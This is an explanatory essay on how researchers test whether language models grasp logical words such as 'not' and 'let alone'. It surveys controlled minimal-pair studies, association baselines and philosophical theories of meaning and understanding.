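Only the last model passes both kinds of item, because its response depends on which rock comes after "let alone".

The same idea would improve the tests of "few". After "Few postmen carry", probability should shift away from the related word, "mail". After "Few people leave home without their", it should shift toward the related word, "keys", and away from a word such as "piano". A model in which "few" just makes related words less probable would pass the first test but fail the second.

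### Which models pass

Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues tested 36 models on about 3,500 pairs for each of the four phrases. They also used a difference of differences to test whether the models had learned the phrases' grammar. For example, "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" sounds wrong because the phrase normally needs a negative word before it, while "I could lift a tiny rock, and a huge one" is fine. The table gives the average accuracy over the four phrases for some of the models, where chance is 50%.

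| Model | Parameters | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin encoder | 68 million | 32.0% | 92.9% |
| Pythia | 160 million | 36.2% | 98.0% |
| Pythia | 410 million | 52.0% | 99.4% |
| Ettin encoder | 400 million | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 56.9% | 96.7% |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 86.7% | 96.4% |
| OPT | 6.7 billion | 63.1% | 97.0% |
| Olmo 3 | 7 billion | 80.1% | 94.6% |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 96.5% | 96.3% |

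Most models with fewer than about 400 million parameters scored at or below chance on meaning. All 18 models with at least 400 million scored above 50%, but only seven of them reached 80%. Size clearly helped, but the researchers found no clear separate effect of the amount of training data after accounting for size.

The meaning scores in the table come from the plausible items, so on their own they can't rule out that "let alone" merely strengthened the models' expectations. The lowest scores may be due to the phrase weakening those expectations. A score of 32% means that the phrase usually shifted the preference in the wrong direction, which is what would happen if it weakened a model's expectations.

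The paper reports results on implausible items for three of the best models at many points during training. The largest Pythia model's accuracy rose along similar paths on both kinds of item, but ended higher on the plausible ones. The two Ettin models' accuracy jumped early on the plausible items but not on the implausible ones, where it did not rise consistently above chance until much later. Strengthened expectations would produce this early pattern. A researcher who had tested an early copy of these models on plausible items alone could have concluded too soon that they had learned the meaning.

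### Grammar before meaning

In the largest Pythia, accuracy on the grammar of the phrases peaked long before accuracy on their meaning. Gains on meaning had a correlation of 0.48 with gains on the part of Ivanova and colleagues' test that covers physical relations such as size, but almost no correlation with gains on the grammar of the phrases. This fits the idea that a model needs some knowledge of scales before it can use "let alone" to place things on a scale. But the evidence is only a correlation, and the meaning test may simply be harder because it requires the model to connect two sentences.

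*Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* found the opposite order. The researchers trained small models on speech to children and on other kinds of text, then tested them on sentence pairs such as "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" and the same sentence with "try" instead of "sit". After one pass through the speech to children, a model got almost 80% of the verb pairs right, but under 60% of the pairs testing subject-verb agreement.

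The verb pairs are easier to pass by association, because "sit" goes with "stool" whatever the order of the words. In the same study, researchers shuffled the words within every training sentence, so the model could still learn which words occur together but not how English orders them. Its accuracy on the verb pairs fell from 92.9% to about 80%. So "meaning comes first" and "grammar comes first" can both be true, depending on how much of the meaning test a model can pass by association.

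### An earlier test with colored crates

A year earlier, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) reported a clear failure on "let alone" in *Unpacking Let Alone*. They trained two copies of a model with 97 million parameters on about 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a person meets while growing up. "Let alone" appeared fewer than 300 times in this text. One test item was "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone the red crate", followed by a sentence saying which crate was heavier. The control sentence used "and" instead.

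The researchers tested each item with the colors in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model got both right, so chance was 25%. The models scored 4.9%. A score that far below chance suggests a fixed bias. For example, if "let alone" always makes a model favor the red crate, the model gets one order right and the other wrong, so the item counts as incorrect. On three grammatical rules for the phrase, the same models scored between 88% and 99%. They still scored at least 92% on these rules when the researchers removed all four phrases from the training text, so they must have learned the grammar mostly from other expressions.

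Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues later criticized these items because nothing about red or blue suggests a scale. A model might have learned what "let alone" means in ordinary sentences and still fail to work out that the color stands for a difference in weight. Items about tiny and huge rocks avoid this difficulty. But the crate items have the advantage that a model can't use knowledge of the world to guess which crate is heavier, as it can with the rocks.

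GPT-4.1, a much larger commercial model, got 94% of the crate items right when the researchers asked it which sentence was more likely to be true. This result came from prompting, so it isn't directly comparable with the 4.9%. Scoring the crate items with the larger Pythia models would show whether those models' success depends on a familiar scale.

The 2026 paper states that models trained on about as much text as a person encounters fail all of its meaning tests. But its results tables list no model trained on fewer than 3 billion tokens, so the evidence for this failure still comes mainly from the crates.

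### What a learned phrase pattern could explain

Passing both the plausible and the implausible items rules out several simple explanations, but a model could still pass by learning a pattern in how people use the phrase. Such patterns can produce many correct answers. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests words like "ever" that depend on a negative or similar context. A program that only counted sequences of up to five words ranked 62% of the English pairs correctly, and between 53% and 80% of the pairs in each of nine other languages.

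Counting five-word sequences would not work for the rocks example, because too many words separate "let alone" from "easier" or "harder". But a language model can learn looser patterns over longer distances, and it might learn that whatever comes after "let alone" goes with "harder". A model that learned this would pass the plausible items, the implausible ones and the balanced versions of both, at least when the opening says that somebody couldn't do something, as it does in all the paper's examples.

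The pattern fails when the thing after "let alone" is the easier one. The linguists who first analyzed "let alone" in detail gave the example "You have enough material for a semester, let alone a week", which Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues mention in a footnote. A week takes less material than a semester, so a test could compare "Filling a week is easier than filling a semester" with the same sentence containing "harder". A model that had only learned to connect the second thing with "harder" would wrongly shift toward it. Neither study included such items in its test of meaning.

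New kinds of sentence help here because a pattern learned from common uses may not extend to them. But they also make the test harder in other ways, since a model may never have seen the phrase in such a sentence.

### Crossing two contexts with two statements

In the "let alone" test, the control sentence leaves open which follow-up is true. In each of the 4,374 items that Ivanova and colleagues built, such as the one about Ali and the piano, the two contexts make different statements true. Some contexts contain "not" or "cannot", as in the next table, which uses invented surprisals.

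| Context | "The box is transparent" | "The box is opaque" |
|---|---|---|
| Ali can see through the box. | 10 bits | 16 bits |
| Ali cannot see through the box. | 12 bits | 17 bits |

The scoring compares the surprisals within each column. "The box is transparent" has a lower surprisal after "can", as it should. "The box is opaque" should have a lower surprisal after "cannot", but it doesn't, so the model earns half a point.

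The model would have received full credit under a difference of differences, because its preference for "transparent" falls from 6 bits to 5 when "cannot" replaces "can". The crossed design is therefore stricter when a researcher requires the model to get both comparisons right.

A model could still pass this comparison by associating the context with the statement. In another item, someone who "cannot be depended upon" is "untrustworthy". A model could get this right by giving unfavorable words a higher probability after "cannot", without combining "cannot" with "be depended upon". An item such as "Ali cannot be blamed", followed by "Ali is innocent" or "Ali is guilty", would expose this shortcut, because the favorable word is the correct one.

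To estimate how much association could explain, Ivanova and colleagues used word2vec, a 2013 method that represents each word by a list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. They added up the lists for all the words in each context and each statement, then checked which context was more similar to the statement. This scored 39%, less than a coin toss would, probably partly because adding up the lists ignores word order. "The vase occupies more space than the book" and "The book occupies more space than the vase" get the same total, so the method can't distinguish them.

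Word2vec's low score shows that this simple kind of word association can't account for the best language model's 80%. But the language models tended to do better in the parts of the test where word2vec did better, while people did not, which suggests that association helped the models.

A baseline of this kind can also show when association matters. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) used transcripts in which one token marks something in the surroundings and another stands for the spoken word. It measured how much the first token lowered the surprisal of the second. Early in training, this effect largely depended on how often the two tokens had occurred near each other in the training data. Later improvements no longer followed these counts, so the models must have been using something more than co-occurrence.

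### Swapped roles

*CxMP* extends the comparison to nine constructions, sentence patterns that carry meaning of their own. For example, "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt" conveys that Gianna provided the receipt, although "left" on its own doesn't mean "gave". Oba and Sugawara, who built the test, ask about both roles and then swap the names:

| Context | Who provided the receipt? | Who received it? |
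|---|---|---|
| Gianna left Nancy with a receipt. | Gianna | Nancy |
| Nancy left Gianna with a receipt. | Nancy | Gianna |

A model that always favors "Gianna" gets two of the four right, and so does one that always favors the first name in the context. To get all four right, a model has to use both the order of the names and the question.

The test has about 43,000 pairs, which GPT-5 helped to write. In a sample checked by people, the majority of three answers matched the intended answer on about 97% of items. Small models trained on about as much text as a person encounters scored near chance. Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters had trouble with some constructions, while GPT-5, tested by prompting, did well on most of them.

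One of the nine is "let alone", as in "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma", which implies that Emma is harder to help. The two names suggest no scale, so these items have the same difficulty as the colored crates. *CxMP* also has no control sentence with "or" and relies on swapping the names instead. Among the Pythia models, scores on this construction improved substantially only in the larger ones. In Llama-3.1, further training to follow instructions lowered the scores on "let alone" but raised them on many of the other constructions.

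The swaps also show how the way models reach their answers changes during training. Early on, two OLMo-2 models scored about the same on the original and swapped versions because they were mostly guessing. The differences then grew, as if the models had picked up shortcuts such as favoring the nearest name, and shrank again as accuracy improved. An average over all the items would have hidden this middle stage, since a shortcut that is right half the time gets the same score as guessing.

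### Invented words and imaginary settings

Using names removes some associations, but "receipt" and "provided" still have associations of their own. Researchers can remove more by inventing words. In a 2006 experiment, people could say a lot about the event in "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax" from the sentence's structure alone.

For *CxMP*, Oba and Sugawara tested Llama-3.1-70B on four constructions after replacing the nouns, verbs and other content words with invented ones. Its scores fell sharply in all four, to slightly above chance. The model had evidently relied on the familiar words for much of its success. But invented words are also hard to process for reasons unrelated to meaning, because a model has never seen them and may split them into unusual tokens. Oba and Sugawara acknowledge that such sentences may understate a model's ability. They also didn't test people on these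 sentences, so their results are only loosely comparable with the 2006 experiment.

An imaginary setting keeps the words familiar but changes the facts. Suppose that in a story, postmen in a certain country deliver oil and never touch mail. Replacing "most" with "few" in "Most postmen there carry" should then shift the model's preference toward "mail", the reverse of the usual shift. A model that had only learned to avoid "mail" after "few postmen" would get this wrong. The example of rocks that get harder to lift as they get smaller is similar, except that the model has to infer the strange fact from "let alone".

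### Controlling for probability with statistics

When researchers can't make their sentences equally probable, they can measure the difference and account for it. Wang and Shi (2025) did this in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, using 24 logical forms, each filled with 1,000 different pairs of everyday events. The next table shows three of the forms with invented events.

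| First statement | Second statement | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| If Ana isn't cooking, then Ben is asleep. | Ana isn't cooking. | Ben is asleep. |
| Ana is cooking or Ben is asleep. | Ana isn't cooking. | Ben is asleep. |
| If Ana isn't cooking, then Ben is asleep. | Ben isn't asleep. | Ana is cooking. |

All three conclusions follow, and the two opening statements are logically equivalent. Wang and Shi asked ten open models whether each conclusion followed, and measured the right answer's share of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". This method is prompting, although it uses the answers' probabilities. For Llama-3.1-70B, the right answer's share averaged 77% for the first form in the table, 61% for the second and 52% for the third. People answered the same three forms correctly 90%, 69% and 63% of the time.

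Wang and Shi tested whether the models did worse on some questions only because the wording was less probable. They calculated each question's perplexity, which is another way of expressing its average surprisal per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Wang and Shi then used a regression to estimate the effects of perplexity and logical form together. Questions with higher perplexity tended to have slightly lower scores (the correlation was −0.09), but logical form still had a clear effect.

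Replacing the everyday events with nonsense, as in "Lucille is sweeling prandates", raised the perplexity from about 10 to about 30. But the differences between the logical forms mostly remained, so the probability of the wording can't be their main cause.

However, a difference between logical forms doesn't mean that a model has applied the logic. The regression covered only questions whose right answer was "Yes", so any form that makes a model more inclined to say "Yes" will look easier. Wang and Shi found such tendencies, including a lean toward "No" when the statements were about what must be true. Statistical control also works only for the influences a researcher measures, and perplexity doesn't capture whether a particular word is related to the right answer.

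### Winograd schemas

The best-known attempt to rule out association is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Levesque and others proposed in 2012. It originally consisted of 273 problems, each about what a pronoun refers to. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) gives the example of a trophy that doesn't fit into a suitcase "because it was too small". "It" refers to the suitcase, but if "large" replaces "small", "it" refers to the trophy. Both versions mention both objects, so a model that always favors "suitcase" gets only one of them right. "Small" and "large" are also about equally associated with trophies and suitcases, so association provides little help in choosing the answer.

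Not every pair with this structure works so well. Consider the invented sentence "A tree fell on our roof, so we had it repaired", in which "cut up" could replace "repaired". People repair roofs and cut up trees, so a model could choose the right noun from the last words alone. The swap removes the effect of a general preference for one noun, but not the link between each noun and the word that changes. A researcher can check for this link by comparing "The roof was repaired" with "The tree was repaired" on their own. If the model already ranks them correctly, the item provides little evidence of whether it can follow the story.

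Porada also asked whether success on such problems carries over to other tests of what words refer to. Methods based on language models that improved results on one style of test did not necessarily improve them on pronouns in ordinary text. Porada concludes that current language models do well on standard tests but often fail after slight changes in context that would not trouble a person.

In one of Porada's examples, a system rated a person breathing as very plausible but a dentist breathing as much less so. A dentist is a person, so the first rating did not come from a general fact about people. The experiments date from 2021 and used older models such as RoBERTa, and today's models may well rate the dentist example correctly. But the same check is still useful for logical words. If a model responds correctly to "not" in a sentence about a person, its response should stay the same when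 "dentist" replaces "person", even if the new sentence is much less common.

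## What would success on a well-controlled test show about understanding?

Suppose a model passes a test of "not" that controls for plausibility, relatedness, frequency and every phrase pattern researchers can think of. Its preferences between words must then depend on what "not" does to a sentence. But the test measures only those preferences, so concluding that the model understands "not" goes beyond the results.

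Psychologists take a similar step when they measure traits they can't observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to justify it. Construct validity is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. In the paper's invented example, students' scores on a test correlate with how much their palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Correlations with other signs of anxiety support the first interpretation. If the scores don't correlate with social class or career aims, it is fairly safe to reject the second.

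A test of "not" needs both kinds of evidence. Models that do well on it should also do well on other tasks involving "not", such as judging whether a sentence is true or drawing a conclusion from it. Their scores should not depend on how familiar the topic is or how common the right word is. Researchers often don't collect this evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard tests for language models, and found that only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Most papers defined the ability they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as any definition of "understanding" would be.

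*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that combining many benchmarks should improve estimates of an ability even if each benchmark has problems. But this only helps with errors that differ from test to test. If a model can pass ten tests of "not" by the same shortcut, its average score is as misleading as its score on any one of them.

### How much a pass is worth

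A result supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = P(pass | the model uses "not") / P(pass | the model relies on association)

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. The next table uses invented numbers for two tests. Association favors the right word in the first test, as it does for "dark" after "The lamp was not on", and the wrong word in the second. The researcher starts out thinking the two explanations are equally likely.

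| Test | Chance of passing if the model uses "not" | Chance of passing if it relies on association | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it uses "not", after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association favors the right word | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| Association favors the wrong word | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |

The model does equally well on both tests if it uses "not", but the researcher learns almost nothing if it passes the first one. A failure would be more informative, because the ratio would then be 10% divided by 20%, or 0.5, and the probability that the model uses "not" would fall to 33%.

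The calculation compares only the explanations the researcher has thought of. If a third explanation, such as a pattern in how people use the phrase, also predicts a pass, the 90% is too high.

### Words that work on any topic

Logical words should be what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called topic-neutral, meaning that they work the same way on any topic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Constants* (2005), Ryle's rough criterion was that a foreigner who understood only these words in a paragraph could not tell what it was about. The criterion is hard to apply strictly, because even from "every" the foreigner could tell that the paragraph was about things one can count.

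Logicians have a more exact test, which counts a word as logical if what it applies to stays the same however the things under discussion are rearranged. If a racehorse and the Statue of Liberty traded places, "horse" would apply to the wrong thing, but "everything" would cover exactly what it covered before. "Most" also passes this test, but "few" may be too vague to pass.

The encyclopedia also describes wombat disjunction, a word invented by the logician Vann McGee. It means "or" when there are wombats among the things under discussion and "and" when there are none. A model could learn a similar imitation of "not" that reverses claims about lamps, birds and frogs but does nothing in claims about taxes. That model and one that had learned the real "not" would both get a perfect score on a test about lamps, birds and frogs, so the likelihood ratio between the two possibilities is 1, however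 many items the test contains. Only items on other topics can distinguish them, so success on familiar content is weak evidence that a model has learned a logical word.

A fair test would allow the topic to make some difference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, note that people's beliefs about a subject influence their formal reasoning about it, and that larger models show more of this human tendency. A person who makes more mistakes with "not" in tax law than in talk about lamps may just find tax law difficult. A model with the imitation "not" would fail to respond to the word in any sentence about taxes, even the simplest.

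### If meaning is a role in inference

Some philosophers hold that a word means what it does because of the inferences people make with it. Murzi and Steinberger (2015) explain in *Inferentialism* that this view is most natural for logical words. On this view, to understand "and" is to follow two rules: one may infer "A and B" from A and B separately, and one may infer either part from "A and B". For "not", one may infer "not A" if assuming A leads to a contradiction, and A and "not A" together are a contradiction.

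The case for this view is strong because understanding "and" seems to involve little more than following its two rules. The word doesn't name anything a person could point at. It would be strange to say that someone who follows both rules on every topic doesn't know the word, or that someone who can't follow them does. If this is right, a model that used "not" correctly on every topic would have much of what it takes to understand the word.

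A single kind of comparison tests only part of understanding a word. A word has rules for when it can be used and rules for what follows from it, and the two sets must fit together. The logician Arthur Prior showed this in 1960 with an invented word, "tonk". Its rules let you infer "A tonk B" from A, as with "or", and infer B from "A tonk B", as with "and". Anyone who accepted both rules could infer any statement from any other. A model might likewise treat "I saw James or Olivia" as following from "I saw James", and then continue as if the speaker had seen Olivia. The connective pairs that Merrill and colleagues used would not reveal this mistake, because they test only the first step.

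Inferentialists also disagree among themselves about the rules. Most people would infer A from "not not A", but logicians called intuitionists reject this as a general rule. Anyone who included double negation in a test would therefore have to take a side on what "not" means.

It is also unclear whether ranking words counts as inferring anything. Brandom, an inferentialist, contrasts people with parrots and thermostats. A thermostat responds reliably to cold, but its response means nothing to it. For him, grasping a concept means having "practical mastery" of its inferences, as part of making claims and giving and asking for reasons. A model that only raised the probability of "dark" after "not on" would be closer to the thermostat. It would be closer to a speaker if it could also say what follows from the lamp's being off, give a reason for thinking the lamp was off, and withdraw the claim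 when shown that the lamp was on.

On some versions of inferentialism, even success on a well-controlled test may not show understanding. Murzi and Steinberger distinguish descriptive versions, which concern the inferences people are disposed to make, from normative ones, which concern the inferences they ought to make. On a normative version, someone who understands "not" recognizes that certain inferences are correct. A probability can show how a model tends to continue a text, but not whether the model treats that continuation as correct or merely as likely.

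### Meaning without objects

Piantadosi and Hill extend this kind of view from logical words to language in general. They argue that a word's meaning can't consist only of what it refers to. "Perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although no such machines exist. Postage stamps could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, and we would still recognize them as stamps because we know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. Text contains a great deal of information about such relations, so a model could learn them from it.

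Piantadosi and Hill apply the same idea to logic. A symbol in a system means "and" only if it combines with the system's symbols for "true" and "false" in the right way. In their view, meaning depends on how the system's internal states relate to each other, and nobody can work this out just from knowing that the system was trained to predict text. They therefore think experiments can address the question, and they consider the results so far promising but incomplete.

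Reference still matters on this view. Piantadosi and Hill treat it as one optional part of a word's role, and they accept that Bender and Koller's octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like. Murzi and Steinberger similarly argue that inferentialism, as a theory of all language, has to include links from perception to words like "red" and from those words to action, or language would have no connection with the world. A model trained only on text is therefore better placed to learn "not" than "red".

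### If meaning is truth and reference

On another view, to know what "not" means is to know that "The lamp is not on" is true exactly when "The lamp is on" is false. For "and", it makes little difference which view one starts from, as long as the inference rules never lead from truth to falsehood, because the rules then settle when "A and B" is true. If "A and B" is true, we can infer A and infer B, so both are true. If A and B are both true, we can infer "A and B", so that is true as well. The two views differ mainly over whether the rules explain the truth conditions or the other way around.

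"The lamp is not on" can be true or false only if "the lamp" refers to something. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a model's words can refer. They imagine ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a student called Luke who sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants have said nothing, while Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

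Someone may know about Peano only from one short, mistaken article whose description fits Gödel better. Their word "Peano" still refers to Peano, because they picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to him. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech can use "elm" to talk about elms. Externalism is the view that a word's reference depends on its history and not only on what is in the speaker's head. The words in a model's training text have the same kind of history, so the model's word "Peano" might refer to Peano even though the model has had no contact with the world outside the text.

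Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. They think reference depends on whether a model belongs to the community that uses the word, which may require some intention to use it as others do. In their view, this intention could be slight, like that of a small child who has never thought about reference. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that externalism still requires such an intention. Luke can intend to refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, so the example doesn't show that a system without intentions could refer.

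Word-probability comparisons can do little to settle this dispute. If externalism is right, a word can refer to someone even when the speaker is wrong about almost everything to do with that person, as Luke is about Peano. A model that scored 50% on sentences about Peano might refer to him as well as one that scored 100%. Reference is also a lower standard than understanding, since few people would say Luke understands much about Peano.

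### If meaning needs perception or intentions

Many people feel that someone who has never seen, touched or tasted an apple can't fully know what "apple" means. A model trained only on text might generate thousands of true statements about apples and still be unable to pick an apple out of a bowl of oranges. Ranking words correctly could not make up for this, because recognizing an apple is a different ability.

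The objection is weaker for logical words, which don't describe how anything looks or tastes. Its defenders could reply that "not" always appears in a sentence about something, and that a model without access to lamps doesn't know what it is denying when it says that the lamp is not on. But that is a problem with the model's understanding of "lamp", and the model could still have learned what "not" adds to the meaning of the rest of the sentence.

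Communicative intent is a more general requirement. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. By that definition, "not" means something only when somebody uses it to deny something, and a model that gives "dark" a high probability isn't trying to tell anyone that a room is dark. Someone who holds this view can accept every result from a perfectly controlled test. They expect a model with no intentions to pass if it has learned the patterns well enough, so for them a pass is not evidence of understanding (the likelihood ratio is 1).

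Piantadosi and Hill reply that "intent" covers two things. One is whether a sentence comes from an internal representation of its meaning, which they think models have to the extent that their internal states capture the roles of words. The other is whether the system produces the sentence to achieve something. They think large models probably do some implicit planning, though less than people do. Evidence of planning would not satisfy someone who thinks an intention must be conscious, which Mandelkern and Linzen mention as one condition a skeptic might add.

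### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that behavior can't show intelligence, so the problem may not be limited to intentions. Block imagines programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. A machine stores the whole list. When someone types a sentence, it finds a conversation that begins with that sentence and types the next line, and continues this way for an hour. It always replies sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers.

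Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. Some processes, such as looking up every answer in a list, are enough to rule intelligence out. But if we met Martians who behaved as we do, it would be prejudiced to call them unintelligent just because they processed information differently.

Block's target is the claim that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly. A conceivable machine can refute that claim, just as an imaginary case can refute a definition, so his argument works even if the machine couldn't exist. Block estimates that it would have to store about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

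The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts this but argues that behavior can still be overwhelming evidence. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber 2006) treats a conversation as a sample from all possible conversations. Suppose a system responds sensibly to fewer than half of all possible inputs. By Shieber's formula, the chance that it responds sensibly to more than three-quarters of 1,000 random inputs is below 1 in 10²⁷, so luck is not a serious explanation for such a result.

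A machine also could not pass a Turing test by memorizing conversations, because the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber calculates how long a machine could converse from memory alone. With one bit stored in every Planck volume, a unit of space far smaller than an atom, the limit is about 27 seconds of speech. With a more realistic storage density and a machine one mile in radius, it is under 6 seconds, or about 19 words.

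The same reasoning applies to word-probability comparisons. If each test sentence contains five content words, with 10,000 choices for each, there are 10²⁰ possible sentences. A model with 10 billion parameters has only one parameter for every 10 billion sentences, so it couldn't store a separate answer for each sentence. If it ranks nearly all of a random sample correctly, it must be using something more general than a list.

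However, a model that hasn't memorized the answers could still be using a shortcut. A rule that gives unfavorable words a higher probability after "cannot" needs very little storage and would be right about a huge number of sentences. Shieber's calculation also requires a random sample from all possible inputs, while researchers usually write test sentences from a few templates. A model could get thousands of those sentences right and fail on most other sentences with "not".

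Block also objects that anyone who adds a limit on storage to the definition of intelligence has accepted that what happens inside the machine matters. Shieber agrees, but says behavior can reveal what happens inside, because no physical machine could pass a long enough test from memory. Block also imagines a computer that behaves like a person by calculating the movement of every particle in that person's body, which it could do for years without needing a longer list. Block thinks this computer wouldn't be intelligent either, but that is less obvious than it is for the first machine.

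### What the inside of a model can add

Researchers can look inside real models, unlike Block's machine. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the idea that models are like Block's machine as the position to disprove, and concludes that good performance alone can't disprove it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a network that began by memorizing its training examples and did badly on new ones. With more training it learned a general method for working out the answer, then lost the parts it had used for memorizing. It got every training example right both before and after the change.

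Models with nearly the same probabilities can also reach them differently. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that small versions of GPT-2 and Pythia gave to people's sentence completions. The models' final probabilities had a correlation of 0.92, but the probabilities of people's answers rose gradually from layer to layer in Pythia and changed sharply at the very end in GPT-2. Two models with the same score on a test of "not" may therefore have handled the word differently, though, as with Block's Martians, this difference wouldn't show that one understands more than the other.

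The most useful internal evidence would show whether a model uses the same process for "not" across topics. If it has learned the word's general meaning, the same process should be at work in sentences about lamps, birds and taxes, and switching it off should cause errors in all of them. If it has learned a collection of separate habits, researchers should be able to remove the one for birds and leave the rest intact. The experiments that traced "not" through a model's layers have begun this work, but they focused on finding the process rather than comparing it across topics.

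### Disagreements about evidence and about a word

One way to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart is to ask which disputes would end, and which would remain, if everyone knew exactly what a model does and how.

| Question | Would full knowledge of the model settle it? |
|---|---|
| Does "not" have the same effect on unfamiliar topics? | Yes |
| Does one process handle "not" on every topic? | Yes |
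| Does the model plan what to say? | Mostly, though people may disagree about what counts as planning |
| Do the model's words refer? | Only together with a theory of what reference requires |
| Does understanding require perception or intentions? | No, because it concerns what "understand" means |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the disagreement was about what models can do and how much was about whether to call that understanding.

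A disagreement about a word can still have better and worse answers. Block considers the objection that he is simply giving "intelligent" a new meaning. He replies with the case of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but only by copying each one's moves against the other. Most people would stop admiring Jones's chess once they learned this, although the moves are the same, so the ordinary idea of intelligence already takes account of how someone produces their behavior.

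Mandelkern and Linzen describe a case that suggests the opposite. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, with no contact with the outside world except a screen that displays text and responds to Izzy's brainwaves. In time, Izzy learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that Izzy's words refer to things in the world. Most would probably also say that Izzy understands "not". If Izzy does, understanding the word doesn't require having seen or touched the things one talks about. But Izzy also wants to get out, so the case doesn't show whether a system that wanted nothing could understand the word too.
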